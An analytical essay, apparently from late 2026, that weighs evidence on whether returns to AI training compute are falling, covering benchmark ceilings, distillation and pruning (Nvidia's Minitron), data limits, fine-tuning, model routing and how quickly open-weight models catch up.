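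The record and METR's estimate are both inconsistent with the claim that progress at the frontier as a whole has stalled for lack of returns. They also count against forecasts that treat more training compute as the only source of progress. But they are of very little help in deciding whether to make a training run ten times larger.

Individual tests are even less useful once models score close to 100%. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults, rose from 60% to nearly 100%. The gain is 2.5 log-odds if "nearly 100%" means 95% and 4.2 if it means 99%, so a four-point difference in the final score changes the calculated progress by about two thirds. Even the smaller gain would take about 1,600 times the compute at the slope for MMLU-Pro. The two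 tests may respond differently to compute, but a factor that large suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than added compute. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) similarly reports that capabilities are advancing quickly and the ability to measure them is lagging behind.

Measuring progress by loss avoids the ceiling on test scores but has other problems. The acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's figures corresponds to perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) falling by about 14% a year, up from about 2%. These are again rates per year, and converting them into returns to compute would require knowing every model's training compute. Anthropic published its own perplexity figures in December 2026, but models with similar loss can differ greatly in capability, so returns measured in loss may be a poor guide to what a buyer gets.

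### The Stanford panel and the cost of inputs

The AI100 report of November 2026 is the most prominent recent warning about scaling. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's takeaway that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years and is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier toward reasoning and toward compute used while answering. This is narrower than the headline of Constantin's article about the report in The Next Web, in which scaling is "running out of road".

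Constantin reports that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and thinks compute for frontier models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The shortage and the cost limit how much data and compute a developer can get, which is different from how much improvement it gets from a given amount of compute. A company could get exactly the improvement a scaling law predicts and still have to stop scaling because it had run out of money or good text.

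The panel does not expect progress to stop. In its last takeaway, it calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that, if the pace continues, the next five should surprise people just as much. Constantin also quotes the panel's judgement that AI "is not yet paying its way", because the economic impact doesn't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. But a model can improve on schedule while its owner loses money, so disappointing profits don't show how much models gain from more compute.

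But the distinction between constraints and returns matters less over time. If the next tenfold increase in compute costs several billion dollars, even a constant return in log-odds may not justify it. In that case, the panel's view is a practical version of the last row in the first table.

### Small models that beat big ones

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who also sat on the AI100 panel, makes a stronger claim. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that bigger is not always better, that the relation between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that smaller models now routinely beat much larger ones. In an earlier essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she had asked whether bigger is always better and described this as a decades-old debate in computer science.

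In Hooker's examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard and found a systematic trend. Her data therefore overlap with the main source of the February study, so her findings and the study's should not count as independent evidence.

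Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 8B therefore used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, so outperforming BLOOM would be evidence that more compute helps. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so Llama 3 8B outperformed it with about a fifth of the compute.

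The February regression can explain the Falcon case without any fall in returns. Llama 3 8B's fivefold disadvantage in compute lowers its predicted score by about 0.57 log-odds relative to Falcon 180B. Llama was released in April 2024, in the study's middle period, and Falcon in the first, so shared progress adds 0.70 to Llama's score. The regression therefore predicts a narrow win for Llama even before it adds Meta's developer effect. A newer small model beating an older large one shows that the whole curve has moved. Showing that the curve has also flattened would require comparing large and small models of the same date, built with the same methods.

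Hooker's case is stronger on the reliability of such curves. She argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss from pretraining, that many abilities improve irregularly as models grow, and that the samples behind many forecasts are too small. The upper half of the February data, with 61 models, is a good example of the last problem. But if a sample is too small to establish that returns are steady, it can't establish that they are falling either.

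Another version of Hooker's argument would hold even if the return to compute were the same as in 2020. She attributes much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as having a model write out its reasoning or look up documents before it answers. If a dollar spent on these techniques improves a model more than a dollar spent on a larger training run, a sensible company will shift its budget toward them. OpenAI made roughly this choice with GPT-5.

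### Longer sums for larger models

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Laber, Shafi and colleagues, a group led from Northeastern University, tested whether reasoning models show diminishing returns. They used five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. The models had to add a list of numbers, check whether brackets match, decide whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The researchers made each task harder by lengthening it, from 2 items up to 500.

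At a fixed model size, the chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with length:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the number of items, p₀ is the chance of success on the shortest possible task, and p∞ is the level performance settles at on very long ones. The quantity ν sets how slowly performance decays, and Laber and colleagues use it as their measure of capability. For addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. If p₀ were 100% and p∞ were zero, the smallest model would add 50 numbers correctly about 15% of the time and the largest about 87%.

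Capability grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size multiplied its capability by about 1.6. The exponent was below one in all four tasks, and the researchers conclude that capability improves "with diminishing returns".

This is the mildest sense of "diminishing returns", and the growth is fast by the standards of this subject. A tenfold increase in parameters lets a model handle lists nearly five times as long. Even if the developer also used ten times as much training text and the extra text contributed nothing, each tenfold increase in compute would still multiply ν by about 2.2. A power law of this kind has no ceiling, so the measure is "mighty" in the terms of Fogelson and colleagues, and a big spender's lead on it would keep growing even as returns per parameter diminished.

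Larger models solved harder problems, but when they answered correctly, they did not generally use fewer tokens than smaller models. The compute needed for each token rises with the number of parameters, so an answer of the same length takes about 47 times as much compute from the 70-billion-parameter model as from the smallest. The researchers found no strong evidence that larger models offset this difference with shorter answers.

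That result may not hold for other models. *When2Think* (2026) tested the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo-3, an open model, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM-Plus. The larger version was more accurate and used fewer tokens, while the smaller one tended to overthink. Reinforcement learning made answers longer at both sizes, probably because it rewarded correct answers and did not penalise length. How long a model reasons seems to depend at least partly on how its developer trained it.

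Neither experiment reaches the frontier. A few lines of ordinary code can solve all four tasks in Laber's study, and the largest of its five models has about a tenth of the parameters of R1, the model they were all distilled from. The five also come from two different families of base models. The study shows, under controlled conditions, that size still helps on problems that require long reasoning, but it can't show what a developer would gain from a training run ten times as large as today's largest.

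### When new text runs out

The shortage of data that worries the AI100 panel could cause a true fall in returns. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, adding parameters does not shrink the data term. With DeepMind's published constants, a single pass through 5 trillion tokens leaves the loss at least about 0.11 above its floor, however large the model is. Doubling the text would reduce this gap to about 0.09. A developer who kept adding compute without new text would gain less and less, and eventually nothing.

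The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times, but a model that sees its data too often starts to memorise it. In November 2026, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, reported a way to delay this. The team, at the research group Q Labs, trained models on fixed datasets while varying the size of the model and the number of passes through the text. They then fitted a scaling law with five terms:

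loss = floor + small-model penalty + limited-data penalty + overfitting penalty − gain from ensembling

The first three terms follow Hoffmann's law, except that repeated tokens count as tokens seen. The overfitting penalty is zero on the first pass and grows with further passes and with model size. Ensembling means averaging the predictions of several models. Its benefit grows with each model added, up to a limit.

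Earlier training recipes implied that loss on a fixed dataset would eventually get worse as compute increased. Vegesna and colleagues argue that this was because those recipes kept weight decay constant. Weight decay continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its data. The researchers found that the best value for weight decay rises steeply with both model size and the number of passes over the data. When they adjusted it accordingly, larger models and more passes kept lowering the loss.

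They also found a way to build an ensemble from a single training run. In the second half of the run, they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters, and saved a copy of the model each time the rate reached its lowest point. Averaging the copies' predictions lowered the loss without any additional training compute. They could also train separate models from different random starting points, but each model would require a full run.

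Extrapolated to 5 trillion tokens, the law gives an ensemble of about 1.7 quadrillion parameters for a developer with 10^29 FLOP. That is nearly 7,000 times the 250 billion parameters given by Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

That is a very long extrapolation. One of the datasets in the experiments had 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion. The team tested its settings at up to 16 times the compute used for the fit and found that they came within 0.01 of the best loss. This supports the method well over that range, but 10^29 FLOP is about 25 times the compute that *Slowdown After 2028* projects for a run at Abilene. The result gives reason to doubt that a shortage of text will soon bring returns to zero, but it doesn't show whether compute used on repeated text lowers the loss nearly as much as compute used on new text.

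Such an ensemble would also be hard to run. At two operations per parameter, each token would take about 3.5 × 10^15 operations, or roughly three and a half seconds on one of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed. A 500-word answer would take the chip over half an hour. To sell the results, a company would probably first have to train a much smaller model to imitate the ensemble.

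## Whether fine-tuning and good data let small models match large ones

Distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, can make a giant ensemble affordable to run. It also produced the small model behind the February study's 50-fold efficiency gain. That gain is relevant to Lynch's advice to fine-tune models instead of building ever-bigger ones, because the advice works only if technique can make up for size.

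Mertens and colleagues looked for the models that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro with the least training compute. Their starting point in early 2023, Google's Flan UL2, scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. When the researchers included small developers as well as the ten major ones, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

In their regression, Minitron's smaller compute lowers its predicted score by 1.4 log-odds relative to Flan UL2. Shared algorithmic progress raises it by 0.7, and the difference between Nvidia's and Google's developer effects raises it by another 0.8. These two increases are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 7.5 and 10, respectively.

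A score of 15% is very low. It corresponds to about 23.5% correct answers before the correction for guessing, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.5. By the study's formula, going from 15% to GPT-4.5's score would take about 23,000 times as much compute. The 50-fold saving therefore applies to weak models and doesn't show whether a small model can match a leading one.

The 8,000-fold figure is harder to interpret, because the researchers mention it in passing and do not name the model. If they started from Flan UL2 again, training the model took about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or $160 at the price assumed in *Meek Models*. The regression predicts a score of about 0.5% for a small developer's model with that much compute in the last period. A model that scored 15% would be nearly 30,000 times as efficient as its typical peers. The developer may have found a very good method, used a larger model as a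 teacher, trained on the test questions, or published a wrong token count. Searching hundreds of models for the one with the least compute tends to turn up errors like the last three.

### How Nvidia made Minitron 4B

Minitron 4B was made by cutting down a larger model, Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues at Nvidia (2024) describe the process in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. They ran 1,024 sample texts through the large model, measured how strongly each part responded, and removed the parts that responded least, a method called pruning. They got better results by pruning in two steps, first to 8 billion parameters and then to 4 billion.

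Pruning damages a model, so the team then retrained it by distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token actually came next. In distillation it also learns what probability the larger model, the teacher, gave to every other token. For each position in the text, the training procedure reduces

Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the small model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models agree completely.

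Minitron 4B has 4.19 billion parameters, and Nvidia retrained it on 94 billion tokens:

6 × 4.19 billion × 94 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 10^21.4, the same figure as in the February study, so Mertens and colleagues counted only the last stage of training. They left out the teacher's processing of the same 94 billion tokens and the 8 trillion tokens of training that produced Nemotron-4 15B.

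| What one counts | FLOP | Compared with Flan UL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training only | 2.4 × 10^21 | 50 times less |
| With the teacher's predictions | 5.3 × 10^21 | 24 times less |
| With the 15B model and the 8B step | 7.6 × 10^23 | 6 times more |

Counted in full, the 50-fold reduction becomes a sixfold increase. Put the full amount into the regression, and it predicts 17% for a typical small developer's model of the same date, almost exactly what Minitron scored. Nvidia's apparent efficiency disappears. (This is a little harsh on Nvidia, since the 15B model is useful in its own right and other small models can share its cost. But six models would have to share it before Minitron's portion fell to the level of Flan UL2.)

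The relevant row depends on whether the developer already has a suitable large model. A company that has one can make a small model for the amount in the first or second row, about $24,000 to $53,000 at the *Meek Models* price. A developer starting from nothing would need to spend the amount in the third row, about $7.6 million. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible ingredients of a company's "secret sauce", so counting a teacher as technique is consistent with their definitions. But a teacher's value comes mostly from the compute used to train it, so counting it as technique makes scale look less important for small models than it is.

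Nvidia's own estimate of the saving is much smaller. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that pruning and distillation cut the compute needed to train a family of three models, with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.8 compared with training each from scratch. The largest model accounts for nearly all of the remaining compute.

Other projects have used methods similar to Minitron's. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) compresses an 8-billion-parameter model into Nemotron-H 4B, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies pruning and distillation to a Polish model. Analyses that count only the compute used in the final stage of training will keep finding efficiency gains of this kind.

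Microsoft's Phi-2 may be a better comparison because it wasn't pruned from a larger model. It scored 57.5% on MMLU, the older test, against Minitron's 58.6%. Microsoft trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, between a fifth and a sixth of Flan UL2's compute. If Phi-2 would also score above 15% on MMLU-Pro, that is a real saving, though far less than 50-fold. But a larger model wrote some of Phi-2's training text, and this total also leaves out that larger model's compute.

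### What distillation and better data each added

Nvidia's experiments also show what a model of this size learns without a teacher. The team trained several versions with 4 billion parameters and tested them on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%.

| Version with 4 billion parameters | Tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 150 billion | 24.4% |
| Trained from scratch, longer | 400 billion | 26.2% |
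| Pruned from 15B, ordinary retraining | 150 billion | 24.6% |
| Pruned from 15B, distilled | 100 billion | 37.8% |
| Pruned from 8B, distilled | 100 billion | 42.5% |
| Released Minitron 4B | 94 billion | 58.6% |

Nvidia estimates that all the models used equal compute, except the longer run and the released model, so the distilled versions were trained on fewer tokens. On this test, pruning with ordinary retraining did no better than guessing, and neither did training from scratch. The model needed the teacher's probabilities to score above chance.

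The last row is the most relevant to the value of data. The released model scored 16 points higher than the best experimental version, with slightly less retraining. Nvidia had made it from a version of the 15B model that had been trained further on cleaner text, and mixed some of that text into the retraining. I would not attribute the whole gain to data quality, because other details of the model may also have changed.

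Carefully chosen data can also improve some abilities much more than others. Phi-2 and Minitron 4B score about the same on MMLU, but in Nvidia's tests Phi-2 solved 55% of school mathematics problems and Minitron 24%. On a set of programming problems, Phi-2 scored 50% and Minitron 23%. Minitron did better at summarising news articles, scoring 29.5 points to Phi-2's 1. Part of that gap may come from the test's format, since the larger Mistral 7B also scored under 5 points.

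### Differences between models from one company

In the February study, Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency between models from the same developer. After allowing for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. For two models with equal compute, that is roughly the difference between test scores of 30% and 60%. On the hardest school mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold.

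Fine-tuning probably explains some of this spread. The spread is wider in mathematics, where Zhang and colleagues found further training improves a base model most. But the model-specific effect also reflects errors in the compute figures, changes in a company's methods over time, and models built for other purposes. For example, a coding model will look inefficient on a general knowledge test even if it is excellent at coding.

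The researchers knew which base model each fine-tuned leaderboard entry came from, so they could have measured the effect of fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro by comparing each base model with its fine-tuned versions. Neither the 50-fold nor the 41-fold figure measures this effect directly.

### Training a small model for one job

Fine-tuning costs little because the developer starts from a model someone else paid to train. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on another 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or $24 at the *Meek Models* price. Collecting good examples usually costs far more.

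A common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), also reduces the memory needed. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers, and a 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million of them. LoRA keeps these fixed and adds the product of two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers. Training adjusts only those, less than 1% as many as the original grid has. Rosenblat (2026) points out in *When Smaller Models Win*, an essay published by O'Reilly, that this lowers the risk of fine-tuning erasing what a model had already learned, and that a hosting company can load the small addition onto a model it already runs for other customers.

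Rosenblat gives several examples of small specialised models beating large general ones. LiteResearcher, with 4 billion parameters, beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests of searching for information. Another model of that size did better than OpenAI's GPT-5 series in a few kinds of negotiation, such as over a salary. These wins are on narrow tasks, and Rosenblat does not give the scores. The comparisons are also between a model trained for the task and one that was not, so they are stronger evidence that specialising helps than that size is unimportant. A large model with the same training might have beaten the small one.

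Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes how the company, which builds specialised models, adapted the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to eight uses in business and research. The table shows each system's best score and cost per task for three of these uses.

| Test | Noeri's system | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0% at $0.13 | 55.4% at $0.52 | 40.2% at $0.06 |
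| EnterpriseOps-Gym (business operations) | 50.4% at $0.02 | 35.8% at $0.39 | 22.0% at $0.04 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | 40.5% at $0.92 | 18.5% at $6.40 | 7.7% at $1.29 |

The leads are too large to be due to chance. On PRBench, a cheaper version of Noeri's system performed about as well as Opus at two cents a task, one twenty-fourth of Opus's price.

It is unclear how much of this comes from fine-tuning, because Noeri changes the training data, the model, and the "harness" (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) together. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also may not count as small. Its predecessor, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, though it uses only 13 billion for each token. The Nvidia researchers whom Rosenblat cites set the limit for small models at 10 billion. The two rivals are widely used models, but not the strongest that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

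Noeri reports that the gains hold on tasks its systems had not seen before. That rules out simple memorising, but the new tasks were of the same kind. Since the company adapts each system to one use, the results are no reason to expect its legal system to be good at drug discovery. A buyer also has to recover the cost of the adaptation. If the adaptation cost $10,000, a company would need to run about 25,000 tasks like those in PRBench to save that much compared with Opus at its best setting, but only about 1,800 like those in Harvey LAB.

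A chess experiment shows how far a specialist can depend on one part. Queen, released by researchers at Princeton in October 2026, is a language model with 4 billion parameters that plays at 2,697 on the Elo scale, grandmaster level. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), it contains a network taken from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates 2,987 by itself. Without that network, the language model rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. It had learned to put the engine's judgement into words, which is useful, but the strength came from the engine. (The 514 is not a fair estimate of what 4 billion parameters could do in chess, because Queen had learned to rely on the network.)

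### Better instructions and a larger model on call

Developers can also get more from a small model without training it. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses on a banking test. In one configuration, the system also passed difficult situations to a larger model. The savings exclude the developer's time, and the method needs a reliable way to tell successful runs from failed ones. These results are not evidence about fine-tuning, although headlines about cheap models matching expensive ones rarely distinguish fine-tuning from other methods.

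Routing, which sends hard requests to a large model and the rest to a small one, works because most requests are easy. *AI Strategy* (2026), a personal site that draws on data from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, compares Elo ratings on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini rated 1,417 and its larger GPT-5.5 rated 1,769. A system that sent 70–85% of tasks to the small model and the rest to the large one rated 1,759. At these ratings, GPT-5.5 would beat GPT-5.4 Mini about 88% of the time and the combined system barely more than half the time.

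So the small model was good enough for most tasks but much worse overall, and a firm that uses a small model for nearly everything may still spend most of its budget on a large one. In a routing test by LangChain, a company that makes tools for AI developers, the small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning handled 93% of the calls but accounted for only about 10% of the spending. Claude Opus handled the other 7% and accounted for 68%, so its average call was about 90 times as expensive. The remaining 21% went to a third model, which determined when the small model needed help. Gaining the last six points of accuracy made each completed task 3.5 times as expensive.

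### Small models in late 2026

MMLU-Pro is no longer very useful for comparing small models with large ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among "legacy" tests, and the firm's current index relies on harder coding, science and office tasks.

Ordinary users can now run quite capable models themselves. Rosenblat names Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-OSS 20B, which fit on one consumer graphics chip if their parameters are stored at reduced precision. Qwen sometimes ranks above models that led a few months earlier. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, French-Owen (2026) describes building a personalised daily news site with GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, for about $0.10 a time, compared with about $1 for the previous generation. But French-Owen still almost always picks the most capable model available for programming.

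On easy tests, small and large models can score about the same. In December 2026, 39 models were tied at 100% on SvelteBench, which tests whether models can write components for a particular web-programming tool. They included the open-weight Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98.9%, but that gap is too small to show that Gemma is the better programmer. The scores move in steps of about 1.1 points, as they would with 90 attempts per model, so Astra probably failed once. Even a model that passes all 90 attempts could have a true failure rate of around 3%.

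### Right once and right every time

A Google test, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), addresses that remaining uncertainty. The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers measured how often a model solves a family at least once in four chances, and how often it does so consistently.

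*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them leading models and others faster and cheaper. With four chances, the models scored between 98.5% and 100%. Their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra achieving the best result. Models that score almost the same on their best attempt can therefore differ greatly in how far a user can rely on them.

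A buyer can estimate much of the consistency problem by raising a model's single-try score to the fourth power. The top five models in the exam got 96–98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on consistency. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, so independent errors could explain most of the drop. By the same arithmetic, a consistency score of 18.6% would correspond to a single-try score of about 66%, far below the top models' scores. Kelly and colleagues are still right that a few points on a single try can matter a great deal.

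The exam may also exaggerate the gap between small and large models. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and one of the five was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model. If Flash-Lite failed most often, the filter favored questions that small models in particular get wrong. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the exam, so the results may not apply to text. A company that wants a small model to process text should test it on its own documents, running each one several times.

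## Whether better methods and chips spread beyond the leading companies

Companies that sell cheap models trained to imitate better ones depend on other developers' progress reaching them, and the forecast in *Meek Models* depends on similar spread. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a developer with $1,000 would get every improvement in chips (1.4-fold a year) and methods (2.8-fold a year) as soon as it appeared. Mertens and colleagues, however, conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. When they compared the smallest models that passed 15% on MMLU-Pro, they found that the advantages of particular companies contributed about as much as shared progress (0.8 log-odds versus 0.7).

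### Fixed advantages and growing ones

The two papers conflict less than this suggests. The February study estimates that shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between its first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. That is about 3.5-fold a year, faster than *Meek Models* assumes, although all of it came before mid-2024. The 0.8 figure for company advantages is weakly supported because it comes from a single pair of models, and Nvidia's advantage disappears if the compute used to train Minitron's teacher model is included.

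A company advantage that stays the same size also does little to stop others from catching up. The regression estimates that OpenAI needs only a tenth of the compute that others need for the same result. A low-budget developer whose effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year would make up that factor of ten in ln 10 ÷ ln 3.92, or 1.7 years. Making up Microsoft's estimated factor of 60 would take only three years. To stay ahead permanently, a leader would have to add secret methods at least as fast as its old ones leak. The regression treats each developer's advantage as fixed, so it can't show whether any company does this.

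Fogelson and colleagues reply that any lasting shared progress is enough in the long run. The *Meek Models* formula gives an idea of how long that is. The rows below differ in how much of the progress in methods reaches the $1,000 developer. In every row, the big spender benefits from all of it, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year. The gaps are shares of the starting distance from the loss floor.

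| Progress in methods that spreads | Growth in low-budget effective compute | Largest gap | Gap in year 20 | Matches the frontier of year 5 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (2.8-fold a year) | 3.9-fold a year | 24% | 1.4% | Year 10 |
| Half (1.7-fold a year) | 2.3-fold a year | 40% | 7% | Year 16 |
| None | 1.4-fold a year | 65% | 35% | Year 39 |

The reply is correct, since better chips alone would eventually close the gap. But that could take ten years or forty, and a government or company would plan very differently for each.

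### Methods that pay off only at scale

A published method may still do little to help a small developer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes scale-invariant progress, which raises capability by the same amount at every compute budget, from scale-dependent progress, where the gain can grow substantially with the budget.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which the mixture-of-experts design makes a training run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. At the *Meek Models* price, those runs cost $1,000 and $100 million. Both developers can use the same published design, but it saves 9% of the compute on the smaller run and 75% on the larger one.

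In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured effects of this kind. Their results raise a problem for *Meek Models*, whose three authors also worked on the Gundlach paper. *Meek Models* takes its assumed 2.8-fold yearly gain from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to account for that total by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

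Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

The total is very different for large models. The researchers extrapolate a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and better balancing of model size against data for another 3.7. Measured in logarithms, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the gain.

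A hundredfold gain over eleven years would be only about 1.5-fold a year, slightly worse than the middle row of the table. The 3,360-fold gain is about 2.1-fold a year. A $1,000 run is much larger than the team's experiments but smaller than the 2023 budgets, so its yearly gain was probably between those two rates.

These figures are uncertain. If the largest transformer in the experiments, with 29 million parameters, saw 20 tokens per parameter, the extrapolation covers a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. Over that range, a small error in the fitted slope would change the figures greatly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for changes in the slope and judged them negligible. But it relied on published results, in which newer models were usually larger too, so it would have had difficulty separating the effect of scale from progress over time.

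The switch to transformers also happened only once, and low-budget developers have already made it. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models with both LSTMs and ordinary transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Fast progress in the past is therefore weak evidence about what either developer will gain next.

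Fogelson and colleagues respond that scale-dependent progress would not change their results, because it is equivalent to faster growth in the big spender's compute. This works for the long-run limit, but the timing calculation needs a lower gain for the low-budget developer. Their response leaves that gain at 2.8-fold a year, although the experiments suggest that small developers gained less.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods help only developers with enough compute to use them. If a method needed ten times the compute that $1,000 buys, a developer with $1,000 to spend would wait almost seven years for cheaper chips to make it affordable.

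Davidson is less worried about scale dependence, but he is asking a different question: whether AI could rapidly improve its own software while the supply of chips stayed fixed. He guesses that companies compare new methods with those of a few months or a year earlier, when training runs were only somewhat smaller. In another invented example, new methods look about three times as efficient when the company also triples its compute, and 2.5 times as efficient when it doesn't. That difference is small because the two runs are much closer in size than a $1,000 run and a $100 million run.

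### How far behind open models are

The best direct evidence on diffusion is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI tracks this with its capabilities index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index for computer security. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The most recent estimate is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days until open models reached earlier frontier scores.

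| Date | Measure | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Computer security (UK institute) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Computer security (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka's comparison | 93 days |

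The lag is short on every measure, but the evidence is mixed on whether it is closing. Semafor reports that open models are catching up in computer security. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap on the general index widened slightly between October and May, though a month is too little to establish a trend. The lag also depends on who makes the model. Raschka's 93-day figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, while Amazon's Ergo, the best open American model, was 177 days behind.

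The leading open models are expensive, so they don't show that low-budget developers are catching up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Open models are better evidence about developers with perhaps a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eighth of the roughly 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP used for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released three months earlier. The two models scored almost the same on the index, 142.2 for R1 and 142.0 for Claude. Shared progress of 2.8-fold a year would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3 in three months, so DeepSeek must have had other advantages, or Anthropic must have used its compute less efficiently.

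### Copying, rebuilding and distilling

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with less compute keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined. According to the essay, such companies are unlikely to make up for this by inventing better methods, since the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more.

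Copying an advance is easier than making it first. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and sometimes just hearing that something is possible prompts others to rebuild it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But a copier still has to work out the details and then train a new model, which might take three months, and the leaders keep improving meanwhile. The leaders can also copy smaller rivals, especially those that publish their models.

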